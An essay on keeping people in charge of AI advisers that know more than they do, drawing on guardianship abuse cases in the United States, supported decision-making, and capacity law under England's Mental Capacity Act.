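# Staying in charge of AI advisers that know more than we do: lessons from guardianship and supported decision-making

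## The problem and the legal terms it borrows

Under guardianship, a court appoints someone to make decisions for an adult whom it finds unable to make them. In supported decision-making, a newer alternative, the adult still decides, and someone they trust helps them understand the options, weigh them and communicate the decision. Both are meant for people with dementia, brain injury, intellectual disability and similar conditions, whose helpers often understand their affairs better than they do. AI advisers are now putting a much larger group of people in a similar position.

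Suppose a 78-year-old widow lives alone in a four-bedroom house. An AI system with access to her bank records and tax returns recommends that she sell the house this spring, rent a flat near her daughter, and move the rest of the money into bonds and share funds. Its analysis runs to several pages and covers the state of the roof, the insurance premium, recent sales on the street, the tax due in different years and the likely cost of care in her eighties. She can follow each point, but she could not have produced the analysis herself, and she cannot tell whether the forecast of care costs is sound or whether something important is missing. She is the principal, the person on whose behalf someone gives advice or makes a decision, and the AI system is her adviser. The decision is legally hers, and the sale needs her signature.

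Something close to this happened in March 2026, when Stuart Thompson, a technology reporter at The New York Times, put his family's house in upstate New York on the market using Google's Gemini chatbot instead of an estate agent. In his account, which The Star reprinted as *I tried to sell my house with a chatbot* (2026), he asked the chatbot hundreds of questions over three weeks, pasted buyers' messages into it and pasted its replies back. He accepted an offer of just over $600,000 and estimated that he gained more than $90,000, counting the amount above his asking price and about $36,000 in fees he avoided.

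One piece of Gemini's advice was wrong. It suggested that Thompson state in the listing that he would pay the buyer's agent no commission. A 2024 legal settlement forbids this, and he could have been fined. Thompson recognized the mistake only because Homecoin, the service that published his listing, had flagged it as a common one. His profit is weak evidence of what anyone else could expect, because this was one sale, in a strong market, by a man whose job is to know about AI. The commission error is more informative because the correction came from outside the conversation.

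### Four ways of being in charge

Being in charge of a sale like this can mean at least four things. The widow may set the aims, by saying what the move and the money are for. She may make the decision, meaning that nothing happens until she agrees. She may check the advice, which takes enough understanding or outside help to find a mistake in it. And she may be able to dismiss the adviser. Someone who hires a decorator usually has all four powers and doesn't need to tell them apart.

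Still, a person can control a decision without being able to check the advice behind it. Thompson and his wife had their own reason to move (a second child was on the way), they picked the winning offer, and they could have called an estate agent at any point. But Thompson mostly lacked the ability to check the chatbot's advice, and he relied on Homecoin and the human lawyer he hired for the closing to do some of the checking. His control over the decision also weakened as he went along, and he found it almost impossible to decide anything without asking the chatbot first. FlowingData's *Selling a house with AI* (2026) quotes a passage in which he says he had expected to combine its knowledge with his own judgment and to raise his own skills, but "in reality, I was replacing them."

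A principal can also keep the power to decide but lose control of the aims. If the adviser plans for the widow to have as much money as possible at 90, and she never thinks to object, she will approve a plan that serves a goal she did not choose. An adult with a guardian may be in the reverse position. The guardian makes the decision, but in some places the law requires the guardian to choose as the adult would have chosen, so the aims remain the adult's. That adult cannot simply dismiss the guardian, because a court appointed the guardian. The widow can close her account at any time, but this power is much less useful if she cannot check the advice, because she would need some reason to use it.

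Better advice erodes the power to check more directly than it erodes the other three powers. Each time the adviser improves, its reasoning moves further beyond what she could work out herself, while her signature and her right to cancel are unaffected.

### AI advisers at the end of 2026

AI advice on ordinary money questions is already good, at least by economists' standards. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write the requests they would put to a chatbot about spending and investing. They gave the requests to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's frontier model at the time, and simulated the lives of people who followed its advice every year from the age of 22. More than 99% of the simulated people owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, and nearly everyone over 30 had sizeable savings to fall back on. In both respects, the advice matched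 life cycle theory, the economic account of how to spread spending and saving over a lifetime, more closely than the respondents' actual behaviour did.

Its faults were harder to see. People who followed the advice cut their spending too sharply after losing a job, even when they had cash in hand, and in retirement they drew on their savings too slowly, the mistake the widow is most exposed to. The model also recommended fewer shares to women than to men. Choukhmane and colleagues attached gender labels to otherwise identical requests and found that the label alone accounted for about a third of the difference. The rest came from men and women asking different things. A user who sees only the answer to her own question cannot notice such a bias.

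Many people take such advice. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) reports a survey of 4,000 people by the data company J.D. Power, in which 40% had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months. One user, an IT manager in Ohio, asked ChatGPT whether to put a pay rise towards his debts or his retirement account, and followed its suggestion. *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026) reports a lower figure from a Gallup poll of 5,075 adults, in which about one in five of those who had sought financial advice in the past year had used AI. The two surveys used different questions, which probably explains much of the gap. Strong trust is much less common than use, with only 3% of the adults in the Gallup poll trusting AI "a great deal" on money.

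Delegation has gone further inside the companies that build AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, described the position on 30 November 2026 in its *Technical primer*. AI agents write and run code, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, but they have handed over a growing share of the work in between.

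The institute told the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that it believed, though with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham told a parliamentary committee the same day that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The compact's first guardrail, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.

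Burnham was speaking about AI that could build its own successors, a far larger matter than one house, but the guardrail has the same parts. Doing what people want corresponds to aims, telling when something is going wrong corresponds to checking, and stepping in is close to dismissal. The widow has already lost most of her ability to check.

### Capacity, and two kinds of help

Most people who depend on an expert could get a second opinion or learn enough to ask hard questions. Neither is much use to many adults with declining capacity, who won't understand as much as their helpers do, however much is explained to them. The law has had to settle who decides for these adults, by what standard, and who supervises the helper. Its failures are also documented, in cases of theft, pressure and careless supervision.

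The gap in understanding between principal and helper widens over time both in dementia, where the principal's understanding falls, and with AI, where the adviser's rises, while the other party's stays roughly level. Early on, the principal can still judge well enough to choose a helper and set terms, but this becomes harder later. Shih-Ning Then recounts in *Evolution and Innovation in Guardianship Laws* (2013) that older people, who saw the value of acting early, pressed for legal recognition of documents such as enduring powers of attorney, by which a person authorises someone in advance to act for them once they can no longer decide. The same problem of timing arises with AI advisers, although they differ from daughters and solicitors in ways that limit the comparison.

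The comparison is between two relations of dependence. It implies nothing demeaning about disabled people, and it does not liken users of AI to patients. *A journey towards autonomy?* (2014), a research review by the Office of the Public Advocate (Queensland), starts from the observation that everyone seeks help with decisions to some extent. The comparison still calls for care, because legal systems have denied whole groups the power to act for themselves, including married women and ethnic minorities, as the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities notes in *General comment No. 1* (2014). Disabled people remain the group most often denied that power. The widow's inability to match her adviser does not justify taking control of the house away from her.

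The committee's document interpreting the UN disability convention distinguishes mental capacity from legal capacity, which people often confuse in everyday speech. Mental capacity is a person's ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. It varies between people and, for the same person, with the circumstances. The usual test is whether someone can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. England has a version of this test in statute. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to have one's decisions recognised by law. A woman who owns a house has the first part of this standing but not the second if her country's courts would not recognise her sale of it. The committee holds that a lack of mental capacity, real or supposed, never justifies taking legal capacity away, but many governments and scholars disagree.

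The widow has both. She understands what she is selling, remembers it, weighs the reasons and can say yes or no. The usual test does not require her to be able to find the flaw in a long and expert argument, so the law of capacity treats her as fully able to decide and offers her no special protection.

When someone does lack mental capacity, the traditional answer is substitute decision-making, in which another person decides for them. Guardianship, the main example, goes back in a limited form to Roman times. For most of its history its chief purpose was to protect property, according to Then. Until the reforms of the late twentieth century, an Australian guardian usually received power over every decision in the person's life.

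In supported decision-making, the principal makes the decisions with help from a supporter, who has no power to decide. In Then's account, the supporter may find information, explain it, give advice, pass on the decision or carry it out. The UN committee holds that the principal must be free to end the arrangement at any time.

Formally, the widow's AI adviser is a supporter, because it informs and recommends while she signs. If she signs whatever it recommends, the arrangement is hard to distinguish from substitute decision-making, except that no court has appointed the adviser and nobody has set the standard it must follow. The boundary between support and substitution is also uncertain when the helper is human. *Support for decision-making guidance in England* (2025) points to an Australian royal commission and to guidance from the British Medical Association, both of which reject a strict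 line and count some decisions made by others as a form of support.

### Three standards for deciding about another person

Suppose that some years later the widow develops dementia and can no longer make this decision, so a guardian must make it for her. For thirty years she turned down every suggestion that she sell. She told her daughter she would sooner live under a leaking roof than in a flat, and she paid for repairs that made no financial sense. Now the stairs and the empty rooms frighten her, and every day she asks to live with her sister on the coast. The AI adviser still recommends the flat and the funds.

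Under the best interests standard, the guardian does what would be best for her, considering her safety, her money, her daughter's nearness and her attachment to the house. Expert analysis carries the most weight under this standard, and the guardian would probably sell the house and take the flat. As *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* explains, English law expands the standard to require the decision-maker to consider the person's wishes and feelings. The guardian would then have to take the sister on the coast into account, but this need not change the decision.

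Substituted judgment requires the guardian to choose what the widow would have chosen if she were able. Her past choices suggest she would keep the house and pay carers to come in, even if the adviser can show that this costs more. The extra cost matters only as far as it would have swayed her, and for thirty years it did not. The weakness of the standard is that she never imagined being afraid of her own stairs, and nobody asked her what she would want if she were. The guardian has to infer that from her earlier answers to other questions.

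Which standard applies can depend on where the person lives. When the Queensland office reviewed Australian law in 2014, guardians in New South Wales had to consider the person's views but put the person's best interests first. In South Australia, the paramount consideration was what the person would have wanted if they were not incapacitated. The widow might therefore have lost her house if she lived in Sydney but kept it if she lived in Adelaide.

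The UN committee wants will and preferences to replace best interests as the standard for adults. Under this standard, the guardian, or in the committee's scheme a supporter, follows what the person wants. If nobody can establish what that is after significant efforts, they follow the best interpretation of it. The widow asks to move to the coast. On the most direct reading, she goes there, probably selling the house to pay for it, and the adviser's task is to make her plan work, even if the flat was the better bargain. The committee expressly protects "the right to take risks and make mistakes".

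But her will and her preferences may conflict, and the committee did not define the standard closely enough to settle which should prevail. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* describes George Szmukler's reading, in which a person's will is what they want when they are able to give valid consent, and their preferences are what they want when they are not. The article argues that the will should take priority. Thirty years of refusing to sell would then outweigh her daily request, and the house would stay unsold, much as under substituted judgment. But that argument concerns mental health crises, after which people commonly recover and can resume their old plans. It fits dementia less well, because the woman will not recover and return to her old life in the house.

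More data about the widow would not remove the difficulty. An AI adviser with decades of her letters and messages might predict her answers better than her daughter could, but Skowron, a legal scholar at York, argues that the "best" interpretation of someone's will and preferences is not simply the most accurate one. If that is right, even a perfect prediction of her answers might not be the best interpretation.

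## Guardianship in the United States

Best interests, substituted judgment, and will and preferences are standards for how a guardian should decide. Whether guardians follow them depends on who checks their work. In the United States, state and local courts are responsible for supervising roughly 1.3 million adult guardianships, covering an estimated $50 billion in assets, according to the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Ensuring Trust* (2018).

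### From petition to restoration

Suppose the widow lives in an American state and her daughter believes she can no longer manage her affairs. The daughter petitions a court to appoint a guardian, often herself. A hospital or another organisation can petition too. At first the court has only the petitioner's account of the widow, and her other relatives are best placed to correct it. California therefore requires petitioners to notify relatives, even of a temporary appointment, but a judge can grant an exemption. *‘A false front’*, an April 2026 investigation by the California newsroom CalMatters, describes a professional conservator who asked for an exemption, citing medical and financial emergencies. The judge approved her petitions, and the family of an 83-year-old woman, most of whom lived across the country, were taken aback at how quickly they lost control. The woman's lawyer had told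 the court that she did not want this conservator, whom she found "rude and bossy".

Next, the court needs evidence that the widow lacks capacity. A doctor or psychologist may examine her, and some courts send a visitor to meet her and report back. Their findings are the first information the court gets from someone other than the petitioner, and they can contradict the petition. *California Lawmaker Told Court Her Mom Had Dementia in Family Property Battle*, by Lyons, describes a state lawmaker who claimed that her mother had dementia. Doctors rejected the claim, and the lawmaker dropped the petition once she had gained control of the disputed properties. Her mother had run up tens of thousands of dollars in bills for psychological evaluations, lawyers and a fiduciary, a professional legally bound to manage another person's affairs loyally and with care.

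At the hearing, the judge decides whether the widow has capacity and then grants, dismisses or changes the petition. A lawyer acting for her could question the doctor or propose something short of guardianship, but in many states she may not have one. The court may also be badly equipped to handle a dispute. Probate courts still hear these cases in several states, and Smith, a law professor, writes in an essay for Bloomberg Law that some of their judges have no legal training or run a law practice on the side, and that some of the courts keep no record of the proceedings.

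If the judge appoints a guardian with full powers, the widow typically loses the right to sign contracts, vote, marry, sell her house or decide on her own medical treatment. This list comes from *Guardianships* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. A limited order would remove only some of these rights. The court can also appoint one guardian for her money and another for her care. The appointment is the court's best chance to look into a guardian's past, including criminal convictions, debts and bankruptcies, because afterwards most of what it learns will come from the guardian.

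The guardian's first task is to file an inventory of what the widow owns. Every later check starts from this list, and a savings account missing from it will probably be missing from the guardian's financial reports too. Most states then require reports on her welfare and her finances, usually every year, though the courts decide how often. The judge or a court examiner can compare each financial report with the one before and ask for receipts. Her relatives may be able to object to a financial report if they see it.

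In practice, this supervision is patchy. For *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud*, a study funded by the US Justice Department, Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023) interviewed and surveyed state court officials about how courts find out that a guardian is abusing someone. Guardians sometimes fail to file their reports, and courts don't always review them fully. Most states have no formal process for complaints. Adult Protective Services, the agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults, pass allegations to the courts in some states but not in others, and most places have no programme of visits after a guardian is appointed. Part of the difficulty is that courts are organised for cases that end when the judge rules, as nearly all do except guardianships, which need supervision from then on.

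The widow may also recover, or turn out never to have needed a guardian. She can then ask the court to restore some or all of her rights, and the judge will want evidence that she can manage. The Senate Special Committee on Aging found that restoration "rarely occurs".

### Reform and the GAO investigation

For much of American history, guardians worked with little supervision. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, published its first model guardianship law in 1969, but serious reform came only after a 1987 Associated Press series, *Guardians of the Elderly*. The series reported that courts were removing people's most basic rights with "a few minutes of routine and the stroke of a judge's pen", and then failing to protect them from abuse. The American Bar Association called a national symposium the next year, and many states rewrote their laws, aiming for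 fairer hearings, closer scrutiny of the evidence, more limited orders and stronger court oversight.

More than twenty years later, GAO searched for guardianship cases from the previous 15 years that had ended in a criminal conviction or a finding of civil or administrative liability. It picked 20, from 15 states and the District of Columbia, concentrating on professional guardians and on family members who had taken large sums. In these cases, guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people.

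That comes to about $34,000 each, but the amounts varied widely. Officers of a guardianship agency in Alaska mismanaged or stole an estimated $454,000 from at least 78 people, or less than $6,000 per person. An accountant in Colorado took $2 million from a 101-year-old woman, and her family had to mortgage her house to pay the nursing home. A court ordered him to repay more than $2.5 million, but by June 2010 he had paid $4,366.

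In six of the cases, the courts failed to screen the guardian properly. An Iowa court put an accountant in charge of an estate worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The federal government had filed a tax lien against him five years earlier. He wrote himself 21 cheques from one woman's money while her rent and prescriptions went unpaid.

In 12 cases, oversight failed after the court had appointed the guardian. One Colorado conservator filed no interim financial reports for three years. When the family complained, the court's examiners said they had neither the time nor the knowledge to deal with the complaint. A New York court renewed a guardian's appointment six times in three years. The estate in her charge, which belonged to a retired judge with Alzheimer's disease, fell from several million dollars to almost nothing over six years.

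Courts and federal agencies also failed to share what they knew in 11 of the cases. The Department of Veterans Affairs stopped sending one man's benefits to his North Carolina guardian after the guardian failed to file annual accounts two years in a row. It resumed the payments once he filed them, without telling the local court about the problem. The guardian took $332,730 from the man over 14 years.

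GAO also tested the certification process meant to show that professional guardians are fit for the work. Investigators invented two applicants, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number. In Illinois, Nevada, New York and North Carolina, the applicants either obtained certification or met the requirements for it. Nobody checked the credit history or the Social Security number. The four states were not a representative sample, because GAO had excluded states that required fingerprint checks or long training courses. Still, only 13 states offered certification at all, and those that required it generally exempted relatives.

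None of this shows how common abuse is, and GAO said it could not tell. It had collected hundreds of allegations from 45 states and the District of Columbia, but allegations are not proof, and it chose the 20 cases because abuse had been proven in them. Calculating a rate requires the number of guardianships and the number that were abusive. No organisation kept either figure, and many courts did not know how many guardianships they were supposed to be monitoring. By the time Teaster and colleagues did their research, officials in at least 14 states could readily produce a total number of cases, but none of the state experts could collect figures on confirmed abuse.

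The Uniform Law Commission issued its latest model guardianship law in 2017. It forbids guardianship when a less restrictive arrangement would meet the person's needs, and it supplies forms that prompt the court to ask what the person can and cannot do. By November 2018 only Maine had enacted it, although 18 states had some version of the uniform law.

### California and the District of Columbia in 2026

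California has tried to add a second supervisor alongside the courts. Two decades ago, after a *Los Angeles Times* investigation found that judges were not preventing abuse, legislators created the Professional Fiduciaries Bureau to license people who manage the money and care of others for a living. CalMatters found in April 2026 that the bureau had one employee and nearly 900 licensees. It had received 174 complaints in 2025 and had revoked five licences since 2022. Cases that ended with a licence being suspended, revoked or surrendered took more than two years on average. Even fully staffed, the bureau would have only 4.5 positions and a budget of about $1.12 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

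The bureau's main source of information is an annual statement in which licensees declare whether they have resigned from a case or settled a complaint. The conservator who obtained the exemption from notifying relatives later resigned under a settlement with the family, but ticked "no" to both questions on her statement. The relatives asked the judge to report her to the bureau. The judge refused the conservator's request for more pay, but crossed out the paragraph that would have reported her.

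Complaints about another licensee, Donna Bogdanovich, began within months of her getting a licence. In about 2018, someone warned the bureau that she was moving money between clients' accounts, but the bureau closed the complaint because it had no contact details for the alleged victim. A year later a man named Vinyasi, whose trust she managed, complained that she was not paying his rent. The bureau took no action at the time, and he eventually became homeless. For years she avoided serious punishment by not cooperating with investigators, because the bureau could not then revoke a licence for that. Her scheme was exposed only after a victim went to the Los Angeles police in 2022. She later pleaded no contest to stealing over $1 million from her other clients and more than $160,000 from Vinyasi. She kept control of his finances for almost ten months after her arrest.

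Because the courts and the bureau both supervise fiduciaries, each also has a reason to leave the work to the other. A conservator in Ventura County directed $2.7 million of client money to her husband's companies, with a judge's approval. The bureau's code forbids such conflicts of interest, but when CalMatters (2026) asked about the case, the bureau said it relies on judges to monitor these arrangements. A 2021 law would require courts to notify the bureau when they punish a fiduciary for abusing a licence, but legislators have not provided the funding it needs to take effect.

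In 2026, state prosecutors charged Gregory Oveross, a Los Angeles fiduciary, and his accountant with stealing more than $6 million from five clients. Both have pleaded not guilty. CalMatters' *The state says he stole millions from California seniors* compares the charges with the court files. In one case, prosecutors say, he wrote himself 19 cheques worth $670,000 and left all of them out of the account he filed with the court. California requires a cheque number beside every expense so that gaps in the sequence will expose hidden payments. He left that column blank, and the judge still approved the account. Prosecutors also say that he altered bank statements. If he did, the court was relying on him even for evidence that should have been independent of him.

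Family guardians steal too, and appointing several who could check one another does not necessarily prevent it, because they may steal together. In November 2017 a court in the District of Columbia made Linda Laird and her parents joint guardians and conservators of Laird's 81-year-old grandmother, who had severe cognitive impairments. After Laird's mother died the following year, Laird and her father moved more than $21,000 of the grandmother's Social Security benefits and over $100,000 from her bank accounts into their own, according to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Maryland Woman Found Guilty of Financial Exploitation of an Elderly Incapacitated Victim* (2026). Laird spent the money on jewellery, designer shoes and football tickets. A federal jury convicted her of fraud and financial exploitation on 20 August 2026, and the judge set sentencing for 17 December.

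### Reports, fees and the burden of proof

A weakness in most of these cases is that the court judges guardians by reports they write themselves. A careful court can catch late filings, sums that do not add up and unexplained expenses, but it is much less likely to catch a false account that is complete and tidy. The Iowa accountant, for example, altered the payee on his cheques to make them look legitimate. This kind of supervision is therefore better at finding disorganised guardians than dishonest ones, and in the Oveross case it apparently missed even an obvious gap in an account. Judges also rely on guardians for advice. The Los Angeles Times' *#Free Britney movement revives overdue conservatorship system reform* (2022) cites the paper's earlier finding that overworked probate judges leaned too heavily on professional conservators' recommendations.

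Money makes the imbalance worse. The principal's estate usually pays a professional guardian's fees and legal bills. If the principal objects, the estate may also pay for her own lawyer and medical evaluations, so she pays for both sides of the dispute. In one of the GAO cases, a guardian in Washington state hid a man's will and kept filing motions that went against his written wishes, which earned her $20,000 in legal fees. She received a disciplinary letter and was still guardian to 86 people when GAO reported. A California fiduciary, who had private authority but no court appointment, billed her client for the hours she spent dealing with a police investigation into her handling of the client's affairs.

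The burden of proof is hardest on someone who has recovered. If the widow wants her rights back, she has to make the case herself, and Diller points out that people often have to do this without a lawyer, money or basic records. The order also puts some of the proof out of her reach, because the natural way to show that she can handle a bank account is to handle one, and the guardian now does that for her. Diller would reverse the default, so that guardianships either expire after a fixed term or come up for regular court review.

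An outside review in California suggests that the present default misses a lot. The California Department of Developmental Services is the conservator of several hundred people, and it arranged for two other state departments and an ombudsperson to visit all of them. The visits led to 61 referrals for further oversight. Nearly half concerned how people spent their days, such as attending more day programmes or finding work, which a set of accounts would not show. The ombudsperson recommended ending several of the conservatorships she reviewed, including that of a 95-year-old woman who had been under conservatorship for 44 years.

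### Is supervision the real problem?

Cahn argues that guardianship works in many instances and that its problems come from bad guardians and weak oversight. Guardians who do the job well don't make the news. She gives the example of a friend who might one day find a full guardianship useful, with the right person as guardian. His illness limits his movement, he has no partner or children, and his siblings live far away and are somewhat estranged. Most people never need a guardian because they have someone they trust, but he has no such person.

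She is probably right about theft. Investigators and reporters look for the worst cases, and nobody knows what share of the 1.3 million cases they represent. Abolishing guardianship might also just move the theft elsewhere. Teaster and colleagues reviewed media accounts and found that financial exploitation more often involved powers of attorney, and relatives or carers who were not guardians. But better supervision of guardians doesn't help a person who should not have one, or who lost ten rights when they needed help with two, because an honest guardian with too much power can still file perfect accounts for 44 years.

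The remedies with most support are lawyers, limited orders and audits, and the evidence is best for lawyers. Disability Rights Maine, an advocacy group, studied guardianship cases in that state, and the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview* (2026) gives its figures for 2021. Without a lawyer, 76% of people facing a petition ended up under full guardianship and 21% under none. With a lawyer, the figures were 56% and 33%. The lawyers' work may not explain all of this gap. Maine appoints a lawyer when the person asks, when the court's visitor recommends it or when the judge sees a need, so people with lawyers were probably more likely to be objecting already, and perhaps more capable. But the gap is large, and the group found similar ones in 2019 and 2020.

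The Maine study also shows that a right to counsel protects few people if they have to ask for it. Three-quarters of those facing guardianship between 2019 and 2021 had no appointed lawyer, and among people with developmental disabilities, 90% had no lawyer at all. Someone who does not understand the hearing, or who trusts the relative bringing the petition, has little reason to ask. Pennsylvania's Act 61, in force since June 2024, avoids this problem by requiring courts to appoint a lawyer for people who do not have one, according to slides from PACAH, an association of care providers in the state. Other states are moving the opposite way. Washington has narrowed its right to counsel to people who object to the petition, and Utah has made exceptions for people with intellectual disabilities. A bill pending in Alaska in the spring of 2026 would introduce rules much like Maine's.

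The case for limited orders rests on a comparison from Chicago. *New safeguards approved for Illinois hospitals' adult guardianship cases*, by Hoerner and Gutowski, summarises a *Chicago Tribune* investigation into hospitals that had filed hundreds of petitions over 18 months, often to make it easier to discharge patients to nursing homes. Only seven of the resulting guardianships, about 2%, were limited. At the office of the Cook County Public Guardian, whose staff meet people before taking a case, the share is above 20%. The two groups of patients may differ, but a tenfold gap suggests that whether an order is limited depends heavily on who asks for it and whether anyone has met the person. It is unknown whether limited orders also reduce theft.

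The investigation led to a new law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0547*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A hospital or other outsider that proposes a private professional guardian will have to notify the public guardian and state under oath how it tried to reach the patient's relatives. These guardians may not do business with firms in which they or their close family have a stake, which would have ruled out the arrangement in Ventura County. With each annual account, they must estimate how long the person's money will last at current fees. Those who manage more than $1 million in total need an independent audit every year. An earlier draft would have required guardians to attest that they had met the person before the appointment, but the final version also allows a meeting "as soon as feasible" afterwards.

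Hardly anyone has measured whether audits work. *Red Flags*, an older page by the National Center for State Courts, notes that its warning signs of abuse came from experts' experience because no scientific study had identified any. Pennsylvania is trying a more automatic method. The Unified Judicial System of Pennsylvania requires courts to monitor every guardianship in an online system that flags late reports and possible problems. A newer feature alerts the supervising court whenever a guardian appears in another court case. Kornicki (2026), in *The Truth About Training*, a newsletter critical of the state, reports that the feature has identified hundreds of guardians. An alert is not evidence of theft, since the other case may be something like a landlord's suit, and Kornicki complains that the state has given no figures on what happened after the alerts. Still, the alerts have an advantage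 over the annual account because they do not rely on the guardian's own reporting.

An AI adviser that manages money and reports on its own work is in much the same position as a guardian filing accounts. If the widow's adviser sends her a clear statement every month, she can notice if one doesn't arrive, but she can't tell from a statement, however polished, whether it leaves out a payment. She needs the bank to send its records directly to her or to someone she trusts. Whoever reads them needs enough time and knowledge to do so, which the examiners in Colorado did not have, and should choose which transactions to check without the adviser's guidance. A second AI system could do much of this reading, but if it sees only the adviser's summary, it is no better placed than the judge who approved an account with an empty column.

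## England's Mental Capacity Act and the UN disability convention

A full guardianship order in an American state can take away a person's control over money, medical care and marriage in one hearing. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires capacity to be assessed separately for each decision. A woman may be able to decide where to live but not how to invest the proceeds from selling her house, and she may become able to make that second decision a month later.

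The Act begins with five principles. Everyone must assume that an adult has capacity until someone proves otherwise. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her decide. An unwise decision is not enough to show that she lacks capacity. If she does lack it, whoever acts for her must act in her best interests, and must first consider whether an option that restricts her rights and freedom less would serve the same purpose.

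A person lacks capacity only if she meets both parts of a test. First, she must be unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision; any one of these inabilities is enough. Second, the inability must result from a permanent or temporary impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of each choice and of making none. She counts as understanding it if she can follow an explanation suited to her, in simple language or with pictures, and she may need to remember it only briefly. Whoever says that she lacks capacity must show that this is more likely than not.

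### A refused amputation

JB was 62 and lived with her twin sister. She had been diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia in her twenties and also had poorly controlled diabetes. In 2013 her right foot became gangrenous, and by the end of January 2014 it had come off by itself, leaving an open wound. Surgeons advised amputating part of the leg to close the wound before it became infected. JB sometimes refused and sometimes agreed, and on 4 February she signed a consent form.

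Two days later the hospital trust applied to the Court of Protection, which hears cases about adults who may lack capacity. It asked the court to declare that JB could not make this decision and that an amputation through the knee was in her best interests, with sedation if she resisted. The judgment, *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB* (2014), sets out the evidence in enough detail for readers to follow each step of the test.

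JB's schizophrenia was an impairment of the mind, so the court had to decide whether it made her unable to make the decision. Pravin Prabhakaran, a psychiatrist who saw her twice that month, found that she understood the main benefits and risks of each operation, including the risk of death, and could remember them easily. She often paused for a long time before answering, which he attributed partly to her illness, but given time she could work through the question and make her wishes clear. She told him she had "a horror of the whole thing" and wanted to keep as much of the leg as possible.

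The dispute was mostly about whether JB could weigh what her doctors told her. Her community psychiatrist, called Dr O in the judgment, thought JB could not do this properly because she played down her condition and disbelieved them. But Dr O could give no clear example of irrational thinking, and conceded that JB's approach was possibly a normal reaction. Dr O also treated JB's rejection of the through-knee operation as evidence of incapacity, although the trust had by then dropped that operation in favour of one below the knee. Jack Collin, a surgeon, said that any surgeon in the country would advise amputation, but that JB did not have to take the advice.

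The judge, Peter Jackson, found that JB had capacity and refused the trust's application, without ruling on her best interests. He warned against letting "the tail of welfare" wag "the dog of capacity", meaning that doctors should not conclude that a patient cannot decide because they dislike her decision. One surgeon had written of a "window of opportunity" now that JB had consented. Jackson saw a danger that people would regard her as capable only when she followed medical advice.

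The evidence also shows how much can depend on the assessor. The previous October, a clinical psychologist had assessed JB twice in one day and reached opposite conclusions. JB talked more freely to Prabhakaran than to Dr O, perhaps because he was not involved in the order that kept her on antipsychotic medication.

### Being outclassed is not incapacity

JB knew much less about amputation than her surgeons, but this did not count against her. Jackson required only "a broad, general understanding", the kind expected of any ordinary patient. She did not have to grasp every detail of her situation, since even her doctors would not claim to. He said that indecision or avoidance is a common response to a horrible choice, and that courts should not demand more of people whose capacity is in question than of everyone else.

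English courts apply a similar standard to financial decisions. In *Fehily and Another v Atkinson and Another* (2016), a woman argued unsuccessfully that a debt agreement should not bind her because she had lacked the capacity to make it. A person needs to be able to understand and weigh a transaction's key features and effects, and the alternatives to it, when someone explains them in broad terms and simple language. Failing to understand the details is not enough to undo the agreement.

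The most useful account of how capacity relates to expert help comes from *White v Fell*, a case decided before the Act. It concerned a woman who could not have managed a large sum of money by herself. The judge did not think this alone meant she lacked capacity, because "few people have the capacity to manage all their affairs unaided". He said that she needed the insight to see that she had a problem requiring advice, the ability to find a suitable adviser and explain the problem clearly enough, and the ability to understand the advice and make a decision based on it. The Court of Appeal approved this approach in *Masterman-Lister v Brutton & Co* (2002), in which a man who had suffered a serious head injury in a motorcycle accident argued that he had lacked the capacity to settle his compensation claim.

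On this view, capacity includes knowing when to ask for advice but does not require knowing as much as the adviser. The Act's impairment requirement further protects people who know less than their advisers. A man with no such impairment who cannot follow a pension contract, however patiently someone explains it, falls outside the Act, and the decision stays with him. If he decides badly, the remedy has to come from elsewhere, such as the rules on what advisers may sell.

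A person may hear out a better-informed adviser, reject the advice and still have the mental capacity to decide. In 2024 the Court of Appeal considered the case of a 19-year-old woman with a rare mitochondrial disease who did not accept her doctors' view that she was dying. The trial judge had found that she lacked the capacity to make decisions about her treatment, although all the expert witnesses thought she had it. According to the law reporter ICLR, the appeal judges set that finding aside, partly because the trial judge had not given adequate reasons for disagreeing with the experts. Disbelief can still be evidence that someone is unable to weigh information, for example when it comes from a delusion.

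### Best interests and the person's wishes

If JB had lacked capacity, Jackson would have had to decide for her. The Act lists steps for working out a person's best interests but does not define the term. The first is to ask whether she is likely to regain capacity and when, since some decisions can wait. The decision-maker must encourage her to take part as fully as possible, and must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote down while she had capacity, along with the beliefs and values that would have influenced her. Where practicable and appropriate, the decision-maker must also consult her carers, anyone she has named, and anyone who holds a power of attorney for her. The Act forbids the decision-maker from judging her best interests merely by her age, appearance or condition.

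No factor on the list outranks another, so judges have had to decide how much weight to give a person's wishes. In the leading case, *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), a hospital asked for permission to withhold life-sustaining treatments from a patient who could not decide for himself. The UK Supreme Court refused to equate his wishes with what a reasonable patient would think. In a passage quoted by the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, it held that the purpose of the best interests test is "to consider matters from the patient's ...", though this does not mean that the patient's wishes must prevail.

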